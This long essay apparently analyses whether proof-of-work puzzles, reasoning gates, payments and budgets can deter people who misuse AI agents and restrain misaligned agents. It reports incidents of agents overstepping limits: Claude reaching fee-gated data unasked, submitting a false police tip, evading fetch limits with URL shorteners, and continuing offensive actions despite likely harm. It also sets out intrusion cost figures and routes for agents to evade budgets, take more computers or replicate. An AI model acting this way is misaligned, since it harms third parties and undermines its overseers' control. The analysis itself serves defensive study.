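| Reading test, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about $310 |
| Reasoning gate at 46,000 tokens, with GPT-6 Luna | $23,000 |
| Reasoning gate at 46,000 tokens, with Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,840,000 |

The reading test largely solves the website's own cost problem, since it needs no language model once the texts are ready, but it is easier to get around. A simple script that looks for matching words near each other answered 21 percent of the questions correctly, in about three milliseconds each. If it can keep trying, it will get in after about five attempts without using any tokens. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple scripts can answer. But their collection has only 40 prepared texts, and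 they warn that someone who sees enough questions could work out the patterns. An AI model could then write a script to answer them, and the attacker would pay for that model only once.

As with Anubis, a single pass can also cover many requests. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client could use a model to pass the test and then continue with an ordinary script. Reasoning gates can likewise give an agent access for a whole session. If a session covers a hundred pages, the cost of using GPT-6 Luna to solve the gate falls from $23,000 to $230 per million pages. That could still deter a scraper with little money, but one that collects valuable data would probably pay.

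*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) uses the cost of tokens against scammers whose messages come from language models. The intended victim asks the scammer's model for a difficult piece of mathematical code, then for a list of its fatal flaws, then for a complete rewrite, and so on. Nobody has to check the answers, because they don't need to be right. A scammer could limit the cost by ending conversations that get too long, whereas an agent at a reasoning gate has to finish the puzzle to get in.

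### What if models need fewer tokens?

The charge depends on how many tokens a model uses per attempt and how many attempts it needs. AI companies are trying to reduce both because customers want lower bills. *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that OpenAI trained the model to complete tasks "in fewer tokens with fewer retries". If a future cheap model needed 500 tokens per attempt and was right 95 percent of the time, a correct answer would take about 530 tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's price, a million correct answers would cost about $260 instead of $23,000.

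Prices per token are falling too. Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the previous version. Lower prices reduce what the attacker pays, but they don't change the ratio between the two sides' costs, because puzzles also become cheaper to write.

A website could respond by requiring more puzzles, but that would also raise its own costs and make honest agents wait longer. It could make each puzzle harder, but it would have to find questions that the latest models fail and that still have one clear answer. Vaguer clues make a model fail more often without necessarily making it think longer. They also produce more puzzles like "PECKAGE", which an honest agent could answer sensibly and still get wrong. With a hash puzzle, by contrast, the website can make up for faster computers by adding one bit of difficulty, and the puzzle stays just as fair.

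### People without an agent

To find out whether an attacker could hire people to solve the puzzles, Kumar and colleagues asked ten people to try the gates without help from a language model. Two got in without using the internet, and six with it. They took 11 minutes or more on average. The results suggest that hiring people would be slow and unreliable. At $2 an hour, 11 minutes of work costs about 37 cents, 16 times as much as using GPT-6 Luna.

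But the same difficulty would shut out many ordinary visitors, since four of the ten people failed even with internet access. Kumar and colleagues would let people without an agent log in or be verified through their device instead, so the gate would work only as well as the website's identity checks. Anubis makes people wait a few seconds while their browser does the work, whereas a reasoning gate would make some of them pay an AI company to read a web page.

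## Would a charge per action deter people who misuse AI agents?

Misuse means a person directing an agent to do harm, usually for money. Suppose each of the agent's actions costs m to run and brings in g on average, counting the actions that fail. If websites charge for every action, the misuser loses money only if the charge exceeds g − m, the average profit per action without it. For example, if an action costs ten cents to run and brings in a dollar, a ten-cent charge doubles the misuser's costs but still leaves a profit of 80 cents.

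*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives a formal version of this model, in which the gain depends on how well the victim is defended. If a successful attack brings in b and the defender blocks a share p of attempts, attacking is profitable while b(1 − p) is greater than the cost of an attempt. If a success is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $10, the defender must block more than 99 percent of attempts to make attacking unprofitable. Charging another $10 per attempt lowers that threshold to 98 percent, so a charge can make up for slightly weaker defences.

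*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even low success rates remain profitable when attackers can try on a massive scale, particularly as models get cheaper to run. A charge per action has the best chance of deterring these attackers because, like spammers, they rely on many cheap attempts.

The model leaves out people who misuse agents for reasons other than money. A spy or saboteur may value one successful break-in more than any charge a website could set. The model also treats misusers' methods as fixed, but a charge would give them a reason to choose targets more carefully, as advertisers who pay postage already do, and an agent can help them choose.

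### What a second of computing costs

Holori's *AWS c9g.large Price* listed a cloud machine with two processors at $0.0869 an hour in August 2026, or about 4.3 cents an hour per processor. At that price, running one processor for the two puzzle times that Laurie and Clayton calculated for email, 43.2 seconds and 346 seconds, would cost about 0.05 cents and 0.42 cents.

Other prices give similar results. Amazon charges 5 cents an hour for extra processor time on some of its smaller machines, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2*. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs pricing* works out at about 2.8 cents for spare capacity, and a customer who commits to Amazon's machine for three years can get it for about 1.9 cents. (By coincidence, 4.3 cents an hour is $1.04 a day, almost exactly what Laurie and Clayton thought a spammer's own machine cost to run in 2004. The machine of 2026 is much faster, so a 43.2-second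 puzzle has to be harder.)

An attacker might pay much less than the prices above, which assume that the attacker pays for the computing and that the puzzle resists graphics cards. With stolen computers, the cost is mainly the mining income given up, estimated earlier at about 2 cents a day, which makes every puzzle about 48 times cheaper. Solving a plain hash puzzle would also be far cheaper on rented graphics cards than on ordinary processors.

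### Which kinds of misuse would stop paying?

The table gives the rough gain per action, after running costs, for six kinds of misuse. It also gives the puzzle time that would cancel that gain at 4.3 cents an hour. Only the values for pharmacy spam and ransomware start from published figures. The others are assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Misuse | Gain left per action | Puzzle time that would cancel it |
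|---|---|---|
| Sending a pharmacy advertisement | $0.000008 | 0.65 seconds |
| Scraping a web page | $0.00008 (assumed) | 6 seconds |
| Trying a leaked password on another site | $0.001 (assumed) | 83 seconds |
| Opening a fake account | $0.05 (assumed) | 69 minutes |
| Breaking into a company for ransom, per charged action | $1.04 (assuming 10,000 actions) | 24 hours |
| Writing to a chosen fraud victim | $2 (assumed) | 46 hours |

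A 43.2-second puzzle would stop the advertisements and the scraping, and a 346-second puzzle would also stop the password guessing. Neither puzzle would have much effect on the other three.

**Bulk messages.** The value comes from the Storm campaign, which earned about $8 per million emails. An agent could not profitably have written those emails one by one, even without a charge. At the price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheap model, a 200-token message costs a hundredth of a cent to write, 13 times what each Storm email earned. A spammer would use an agent only if personal messages sold much better. At about $98 an order, the spammer would need one sale per 157,000 messages to cover the model and a 43.2-second puzzle, or one per 23,000 to cover the model and a 346-second puzzle. Storm's one sale per 12.4 million messages would cover neither, but Howard Carmack, the "Buffalo Spammer", reportedly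 made one per 2,800, which would be enough to cover the model and either puzzle.

**Scraping.** If a scraper earns $100 per million pages and spends $24 of that running a browser for two seconds per page, a puzzle that adds about six seconds of computing per page would remove the profit. If one solution covers a hundred pages, the puzzle would have to take more than ten minutes.

**Password guessing.** Many people use the same password on several sites, so attackers take passwords leaked from one site and try them on others. The table is based on the assumptions that one in a thousand works and that an account sells for a dollar. A puzzle suits this case better than most, because an honest person logs in to a site a few times a day at most, while an attacker may try millions of accounts. Locking an account after several wrong guesses doesn't help if the attacker tries only one password on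 each account. If only one password in 10,000 worked, a puzzle of about eight seconds would be enough.

**Fake accounts.** Suppose a seller gets ten cents for an account and spends five on a phone number and a CAPTCHA. The 346-second puzzle would cost less than a tenth of the remaining five cents. That is about what solving services charge for the most expensive CAPTCHAs, so the puzzle would roughly double an expense that fake-account sellers can evidently afford.

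**Targeted fraud.** If one in every thousand people contacted sends the fraudster $2,000, each first message earns $2 on average. At GPT-6 Luna's price, an agent can write 20,000 tokens to each person for one cent. Even if the fraudster had to solve a 346-second puzzle for each of 50 messages to the same person, the puzzles would cost only 21 cents in total.

Stolen computers raise all of these limits. With a botnet, a puzzle would have to take about half a minute of computing to cancel the profit on a pharmacy advertisement, five minutes for a scraped page and more than an hour for a password guess. The 43.2-second puzzle would then stop only the advertisements.

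A charge could also push misusers from the top of the table towards the bottom. A fraudster who pays 0.42 cents for each message has a reason to first find out who is likely to fall for it. GPT-6 Luna can write a 500-token assessment of a potential victim for about a seventeenth of that charge. Fewer people would get fraudulent messages, but each message might be more convincing.

### Breaking into a company network

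The best figure for the cost of an intrusion comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

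Suppose the agent had to solve a puzzle for each of 10,000 actions during the attack. That is probably a high estimate, since it means one action every five and a half seconds throughout the median run. The puzzles would add about $5 to the $168 at 43.2 seconds each, or about $42 at 346 seconds each.

The conditions of the test limit how far the $168 figure applies to real attacks. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it and responding. The models started with no login details or internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than the Institute intended. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real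 users. A real intrusion could cost several times as much, particularly if defenders kept interrupting it. But if the model's costs were higher, the charge would be an even smaller part of the total.

The gain from a successful intrusion is much larger than either cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a criminal group that makes 200 ransomware attacks a year, locking victims' files and demanding payment. It estimates that 6.4 percent of attacks succeed and that each success brings in $165,000 on average, or $10,560 per attempt. About 20 percent of each ransom goes to whoever supplies the ransomware. These are estimates from a model, and the $168 cost comes from a different kind of target, but the gap is so large that the mismatch hardly matters.

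After the $168 cost, an attempt earns the attacker about $10,400 on average. To wipe out that profit over 10,000 charged actions, each action would have to cost $1.04, or about 24 hours of processor time. An attacker who pays $168 per attempt breaks even if one attempt in 980 succeeds, or one in 790 with the 346-second puzzles. At the 6.4 percent success rate, about one in 16 succeeds.

Better defences would cost the attacker far more than the harder puzzles do. If a company's security measures halved the success rate to 3.2 percent, the attacker would lose $5,280 in expected ransom per attempt, about 126 times what the puzzles cost. Switching to a newer model can also save the attacker more than the charge adds. GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, needed a median of $429 to break into the same network, $261 more than GPT-6.2 Astra. That saving is six times what the 346-second puzzles add.

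An attacker can rent more processors to avoid most of the delay, which might otherwise be a bigger obstacle than the cost. On a single processor, 10,000 puzzles of 346 seconds each would take 40 days, and an agent often can't decide on its next step until it sees the result of the last one. But the tries within a hash puzzle don't depend on each other, so the attacker can split each puzzle among a hundred processors. That cuts the total delay to just under ten hours, and the cost stays at $42.

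### Could a charge protect small targets?

A charge would matter more to attackers who take a little money from each of many small victims. *Mako* (2026) describes an agent that breaks into web applications and reports model fees of about $4.61 for each practice target it solved. The agent may have taken as many as 5,000 steps per target, based on the paper's figures of about a billion tokens for 104 targets, 5 percent of those tokens being output, and about 100 output tokens per step. If a website required a 346-second puzzle for every step, the attack would cost about $21 more per target, or five and a half times as much in total.

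So websites worth between about $5 and $25 to an attacker would no longer be worth attacking. There may be many such websites. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which presents a prototype of ransomware run by a language model, argues that automation lets criminals profit from smaller victims they once ignored.

But the prototype also shows why the charge should be compared with what an attack can earn, as well as with its running cost. One complete run used 23,000 tokens, which the paper priced at about $0.70 but which would cost little more than a cent at GPT-6 Luna's price. A hundred charged actions at 346 seconds each would add 42 cents, multiplying the running cost by more than 30. Yet even a $100 ransom from one victim would cover more than 200 such attempts.

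### Steps that no website can charge for

The figure of 10,000 charged actions also assumes that every action goes through a system that can charge for it. An agent can do many steps of an intrusion without asking anyone for access, such as studying a program for weaknesses, writing its own tools and trying to crack stolen passwords on a computer its operator controls. The two Astra models did a lot of this kind of work in the Institute's test, forming hypotheses and building tools as well as applying known techniques.

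Once the agent is inside a network, it reads files and runs commands on machines it has already taken over. A company could require a puzzle for every connection between its own computers, but its staff and servers make such connections all day and would have to solve puzzles too. The intruder could also use the company's computers to solve the puzzles.

Some attacks avoid the puzzle even on a public website. An agent can exploit a flaw in the software that sets the puzzle, or in a service the owner forgot to put behind it, without solving anything. Viernickel's flood of requests got past Anubis because of a capital letter in a bot's name.

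A charge on every request might even make attacks harder to notice. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers current attack programs easy to detect because they search exhaustively and make a lot of noise. The agency warns that later programs may be built for stealth. Charging for each request would give attackers another reason to make fewer, which would deprive defenders of a useful signal. Nobody has tested this.

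### Cheap and stolen access to models

The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It attributes their low cost to attack programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). An API lets other programs use a company's model, and the resellers sell access that the company has not authorised. Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, where an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

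Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers open fake accounts and take over real ones, then offer subscriptions at discounts of 70 to 90 percent. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation that found resellers using free trials, unprotected customer-support bots and stolen credit cards. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that offered stolen access at 40 to 60 percent off while the organisations it stole from paid the full price.

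Not all the buyers are criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) links part of the demand to researchers in countries where AI companies don't offer their models. The study's title refers to sellers' deceptive claims about which model the buyer gets.

In the deterrence model, cheap access lowers m and leaves more profit to absorb a charge. At 40 to 60 percent off, the $168 intrusion would cost $67 to $101 less, which more than pays for the 346-second puzzles. (The buyer would still have to get around the AI company's safeguards, which the Institute had switched off. Attackers who use open models can avoid this problem. Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who told a hacker conference that the safeguards on the older ones are easy to overcome.)

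Resold access does more to weaken a charge in tokens. A reasoning gate that uses 46,000 tokens costs $1.84 with Claude Fable 5.2 at the normal price, but 18 to 55 cents for someone who buys resold access at 70 to 90 percent off. Some sellers offer a fixed number of requests with unlimited tokens for each, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Their customers pay the same for a puzzle that takes 46,000 tokens as for one that takes ten tokens. Someone who steals the access themselves pays nothing, because the bill goes to the account's owner.

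The fake-account row in the table suggests that if AI companies required a puzzle for each new account, it would cost resellers too little to stop them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a supply chain of account farms, identity brokers and services that provide phone numbers to pass sign-up checks. Another half a cent would hardly deter people who already pay for these services.

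### What would honest agents pay?

Puzzles can't be used to tell a request that serves a crime from one that serves a school project, so agents doing honest work would face the same charge. The request counts in the next table are assumptions, except in the last row, which repeats the figures for the intrusion for comparison.

| Task | Charged requests | Cost at 43.2 seconds | Cost at 346 seconds |
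|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing flights for one trip | 300 | $0.16 | $1.25 |
| A personal assistant's work for a day | 2,000 | $1.04 | $8.35 |
| Collecting pages for a student's research | 100,000 | $52 | $418 |
| Saving copies of endangered websites | 10 million | $5,200 | $42,000 |
| Breaking into a company for ransom | 10,000 | $5 | $42 |

The student would pay ten times as much as the intruder, and a volunteer archive, which earns nothing from the pages it saves, would pay a thousand times as much.

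People who use an agent for something valuable could usually afford the charge. If comparing flights saves someone $20, even the harder puzzles would cost only a sixteenth of that. The wait could be a bigger problem than the cost, because an agent on a laptop with one free processor core would need 3.6 hours to solve 300 puzzles of 43.2 seconds each. An agent in a data centre could finish sooner by dividing the work among many processors. A personal assistant that runs all day would cost $31 a month in 43.2-second puzzles and $250 in 346-second ones, more than many people would pay for it.

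Puzzles would first drive out those who gain least from each request, whether or not they do any harm. A 43.2-second puzzle would stop pharmacy spammers and small scrapers, but also archives, students and services that check many pages for a small benefit, such as broken-link checkers. At 346 seconds, some password guessers would give up, along with many people who had their own AI assistant. Fraudsters and ransomware groups would still make money with much longer puzzles.

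A website's operator could give an archive a shortcut, like the one Dwork and Naor planned for conference organisers. But the operator would have to verify that each request came from the archive, since scrapers would have a strong incentive to impersonate it.

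## Would a charge per action restrain a misaligned agent?

A fraudster who runs an agent chooses what it does and pays for its actions, so a high enough charge can make the fraud unprofitable. A misaligned agent pursues something its operator did not intend, so the agent chooses the actions but the operator pays for them. The charge affects what the agent does only if cost is part of the agent's goal or if its budget runs out.

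Suppose an agent takes an action whenever V > λc, where V is how far the action advances the agent's goal, c is the charge, and λ is the weight the agent gives to its operator's money. Language models don't calculate this explicitly, but the formula illustrates why a charge might fail. If λ is zero, no charge changes the decision. The operator can try to raise λ through training or instructions, but getting an agent to care about its operator's money is itself an alignment problem.

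### Do agents respond to costs?

Researchers have studied this mostly to save money, using agents that do ordinary tasks. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini broke its budget in 32.8 percent of tasks, even with explicit feedback on costs. That is an old, small model, but *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in five leading agents, which were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were not reliably better at judging their budgets (the correlation was about 0.35), though Lin and colleagues think training can improve their judgment.

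*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a simpler remedy, which is to add a short text after each step listing how much of each tool's budget the agent has used and how much is left. The model still decides whether and how to act on this information.

A misaligned agent that had learned to be thrifty might stay thrifty, since misalignment in one respect doesn't rule out good behavior in another. But it could also respond to a charge by looking for a way to avoid it. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) describes a possible example. Anthropic's model Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project when it obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally provides for a fee. Without being asked to, it requested an access token (a kind of digital pass) for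 a dashboard that held the data.

Anthropic and Georgia officials both said at first that Claude had bypassed a paywall. *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Georgia's secretary of state's office then said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. If that is right, there was no fee for Claude to avoid. Any fee that did exist failed to stop Claude, though nothing suggests that Claude was trying to save money.

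### A price, a budget and a rate limit

Suppose an operator leaves an agent running for 60 hours, from Friday evening to Monday morning. The agent starts doing something nobody wanted, taking one action every ten seconds. The table compares several limits. The price per action is 0.42 cents, the cost of a 346-second puzzle on a rented processor.

| Limit | Actions by Monday morning | Actions if nobody checks for another week |
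|---|---|---|
| None | 21,600 | 82,080 |
| Price of 0.42 cents per action | 21,600 | 82,080 |
| The same price and a fixed budget of $10 | 2,380 | 2,380 |
| Rate limit of 30 actions an hour | 1,800 | 6,840 |
| Fixed budget of 500 actions | 500 | 500 |

Without a budget, a price per action changes only the operator's bill, which is $91 by Monday and $345 a week later. With a budget B and a price c per action, the agent can take at most B/c actions. The budget limits the agent, and the price only converts dollars into actions, so a budget set directly in actions needs no price. A rate limit of r actions an hour allows rT actions in T hours, and that total keeps growing as long as the agent runs.

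A puzzle can also work as a rate limit. An agent with one processor could solve only 624 puzzles of 346 seconds each by Monday morning. But with 35 processors, it could go back to one action every ten seconds.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) formalizes a fixed budget by giving an agent one budget for tool use and another for the tokens it generates. Each successful use of a tool subtracts one from the tool budget, but failed attempts don't count against it. That may be reasonable when the aim is efficiency, but an agent probing a website for weaknesses fails most of the time, so most of its attempts wouldn't count. The token budget would still limit the agent to at most 1,000 attempts if it had 100,000 tokens and each attempt took at least 100.

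Agents often ignore budgets they have only been told about, so separate software has to count their actions and refuse any over the limit. The budget also has to be large enough for the agent's real work, so a personal assistant that needs 2,000 requests a day could misuse all 2,000. An operator can reduce this risk with a budget for each task, such as 300 requests for comparing flights, but even 300 requests may be enough to cause harm.

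### One false tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model wrote in the site's form that it might have information about the case. Police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

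A 346-second puzzle would have cost Anthropic less than half a cent. A $10 fee might have stopped a model that had no way to pay, but it would also have deterred real witnesses, whose tips the police want. Any charge that witnesses would tolerate is trivial for an AI company. The spam label limited the harm more than a puzzle could have, because it was based on the tip itself rather than the effort of sending it.

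Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, groups the incidents into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

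An agent can do any of these in a few actions. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but a limit on volume was not the reason.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. By contrast, *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle costs, describes it as rational for an agent to stop spending when it can't find an answer. A puzzle gives a persistent agent a permitted way to continue, so the agent would probably solve it, as Zakaria's assistant did when Anubis blocked it.

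Evidence from more serious incidents also suggests that a small charge would not make such an agent stop. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of earlier cases in which its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. It acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions. An agent that continues despite possible harm to others is unlikely to stop over half a cent of its operator's money. (Anthropic also notes that the models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises and that some tried to stop the task.)

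### Where would someone collect the charge?

The company that provides the model could collect the charge, since it already measures every token and can close an account. It sees each action the model requests, but it may not see what happens next. If the model writes a program and asks to run it, the company would count one action, although the program could send a thousand requests. The company also has no control over an open model that someone runs on their own hardware.

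The operator could instead send every action through a tool gateway, a program that passes the model's requests to its tools. This is the best place for a fixed budget, because the gateway can count actions and refuse any over the limit. But the agent must have no other route to the internet, and the gateway must recognise what each request does. Claude's use of URL shorteners shows how that recognition can fail. A shortener replaces a web address with an alias that leads to the same page, so a rule about addresses may not catch the alias.

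Websites could collect the charge without any help from the operator or the AI company. Each website could detect only its own visitors, though, and might miss an agent that reached it through another service. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, found signs that agents had probed the sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, apparently looking for public data. Two of the incidents included crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts. Some of the requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page on request. If the government sites had required puzzles, the archive would have had to solve them for those requests instead of the agents.

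Enforcement would therefore depend on who controls the place where the charge applies. An operator can enforce a budget on its own agents, and an AI company can impose one on its customers. A government could require both to do so, but the requirement would not bind someone abroad who runs an open model. A website can enforce a puzzle only by refusing visitors who don't solve it.

If an agent got hold of an open model and ran it on computers its operator didn't control, neither the operator's gateway nor the AI company could limit it. The only remaining limit would be the websites' charges, which the agent would meet with computing power taken from someone else, much as a spammer does with a botnet.

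### Would puzzles reward taking more computers?

Under a puzzle scheme, an agent has to use extra computing power for each action. Each additional processor lets it solve another 250 puzzles of 346 seconds every day, so an agent whose goal takes many actions would have a new reason to acquire processors. That reason would apply to almost any goal, harmful or not. Without puzzles, the agent might have no use for more computing power than it takes to run the model.

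A budget that counts actions avoids this as long as the operator keeps control of it. If the gateway allows 500 actions, the agent gets 500 whether it has one processor or a thousand. The agent might then try to change the count, open a second account or persuade someone to raise the limit. An operator can guard against changes to the count by keeping the counter on a machine the agent can't reach.

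The budget gives no protection once the agent runs elsewhere, which is also when extra computers would be most useful to it. So the concern about acquiring computers applies mainly to puzzles set by websites. This concern remains theoretical, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether agents seek more computing power when they have to solve puzzles. Agents already have other reasons to acquire computers, such as running more copies of themselves, and a puzzle that costs half a cent may not add much to those reasons.

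### Making an agent wait

A charge might also help by slowing an agent down, even if it doesn't deter the agent. Hash puzzles are poorly suited to this because an agent can divide each one among many processors. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) designed a puzzle that seems impossible to divide this way. They wanted to keep messages secret for a set time, such as an auction bid until bidding closed or a diary for fifty years.

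The solver starts with a number a, squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, then does the same to the result, for t squarings in all. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding a second computer doesn't speed up the work. To make the puzzle take T seconds on a computer that does S squarings a second, the puzzle's maker sets t = TS.

The maker has a shortcut because n is the product of two primes, p and q, that the maker keeps secret. Knowing them, the maker can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 7, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77, and the solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker instead divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and gets the same answer from 2^4. A solver could easily factor 77 and use the shortcut too, but factoring a large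 enough n takes far longer than doing the squarings.

Unlike a hash puzzle, this puzzle takes an exact number of squarings, so luck doesn't affect the amount of work. A faster computer still finishes sooner, but Rivest and colleagues thought the speed of single computers varied much less than the total computing power people could buy. They knew of no obvious way to divide the work among computers to any large degree, but they hadn't proved it was impossible.

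How long a puzzle stays unsolved also depends on when someone starts working on it. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated the first people to solve LCS35, a time-lock puzzle he had set in the 1990s. The squaring itself may have taken less than the two decades in between, because starting five years late delays the solution by five years.

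If every action required a ten-minute time-lock puzzle, an intrusion of 10,000 steps, each depending on the last, would take at least 69 days. But a thousand copies of an agent working on separate tasks could solve their puzzles at the same time and take 144,000 actions a day. If each copy needed only one action to do harm, the puzzles would delay all the harm by just ten minutes.

A website can get the same delay by waiting ten minutes before acting on each request. This takes no computing and delays phones and data centres equally. Time-lock puzzles are more useful when there is no trusted party to keep the time.

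Delay helps only if someone uses it to check what the agent is doing. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The model had submitted the tip 81 days earlier, and the police had not known about it until Anthropic told them. A ten-minute delay would have made no difference, but a person reviewing forms before the model sent them could have stopped the tip. Long delays also slow useful work. An assistant that had to wait ten minutes between requests would need two weeks to make 2,000 of them, which would otherwise be a day's work.

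### Flooding and replication

Charges look most useful against large numbers of agents. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each have one processor for puzzles and take an action every ten seconds. Together they would reach ten million actions in 28 hours, but a 346-second puzzle on every action would stretch that to 40 days, which could give people time to notice and shut them down. The operator might also notice the puzzles from a higher bill or a busy processor, as Wang and Reiter hoped the owners of infected computers would.

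This works only if nearly every website requires puzzles and the copies can't solve them faster than an ordinary computer can. A capable open model usually needs powerful graphics cards, which also solve hash puzzles quickly. The desktop processor in Bai and colleagues' comparison took 346 seconds to solve a hash puzzle that the rented server with eight gaming cards could finish in about a fiftieth of a second. A puzzle that needs a lot of memory would reduce that advantage.

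Puzzles would slow replication less than they would slow flooding. Suppose the number of copies doubles every 24 hours, and each new copy requires 100 actions that each need a solved puzzle, such as opening accounts and renting a server. At 346 seconds each on one processor, the puzzles add 9.6 hours to each doubling. Growing from one copy to 1,024 would take 14 days instead of 10. Those four days could be valuable, but the agent might not need to solve any puzzles to copy a model to a computer it already controls.

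The incidents so far offer little support for this case. OpenAI's agents allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*). If each scan was a single request, that is about 175 a day, and one processor could have solved a 346-second puzzle for each, at a total cost of about $67. If many of the scans came in bursts, though, puzzles could have slowed the scanning at the busiest times.

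Each of the attacks that Anthropic assessed in September involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with other agents, so a limit on mass replication would not have affected them.

In response to its October findings, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is also changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. After the Georgia incident, it added measures to block that kind of request.

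## Do payments, deposits or verified identities limit agents better than puzzles?

Puzzles waste computing power, and an attacker with a botnet or better hardware pays far less for that power than an ordinary user does. A website could instead charge agents a fee, take a deposit that they lose if they do harm, or ask for proof of who is responsible for them.

| | Does an attacker pay as much as an honest user? | Does the recipient gain anything? | Can an honest user get it back? | What privacy is lost? |
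|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | No, often far less | No | No | None |
| Payment | Yes, unless the money is stolen | Yes | Only if the seller or the payment system allows refunds | A record of each payment |
| Deposit | Pays more, if someone detects the abuse | Only if the rules give it the forfeited money | Yes | A payment record, and the evidence a judge needs |
| Signed identity | Neither pays much | Someone to hold responsible | Nothing to refund | Who operates the agent |
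| Personhood credential | Neither pays much, but each person gets only one | A limit per person | Nothing to refund | Little at the website, but the issuer knows who has one |

### How an agent pays for a web request

The web has long had a response code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, which uses this code to let software pay for a single request. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, describe the procedure:

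1. The agent requests a page or service. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
2. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached.
3. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the server, checks the signature and the agent's balance.
4. The facilitator records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Some servers deliver before this step and some after it.

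Almost all the money is in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. In *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026), the internet company Cloudflare explains that nobody charged this way before because, below a certain price, collecting a payment cost more than the payment was worth.

An attacker with a faster computer still pays the same fee per request as anyone else. One of Lohe's examples is a base fee of a tenth of a cent. At that price, a million pages would cost a scraper $1,000, compared with 9 cents for solving a million Anubis puzzles. A scraper that earns $100 per million pages would have to stop.

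The same fee would add only $10 to a network intrusion with 10,000 charged actions. A fee of $1.04 per action would cancel the intruder's profit, but an honest user's agent would then have to pay $312 to compare flights with 300 requests. Payments therefore discourage the same low-value misuse as puzzles, and do so more reliably, because a botnet's processors don't help an attacker pay.

For a misaligned agent, the balance in its wallet works as a fixed budget, though only for requests that cost money.

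### How much do agents pay now?

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, and found that most were not ordinary sales. In 21 percent, the money went back to the same wallet or stayed in a closed loop. In another 64 percent, the payer and the recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets. Facilitators pay the transaction fees, so anyone can produce millions of such payments almost for free.

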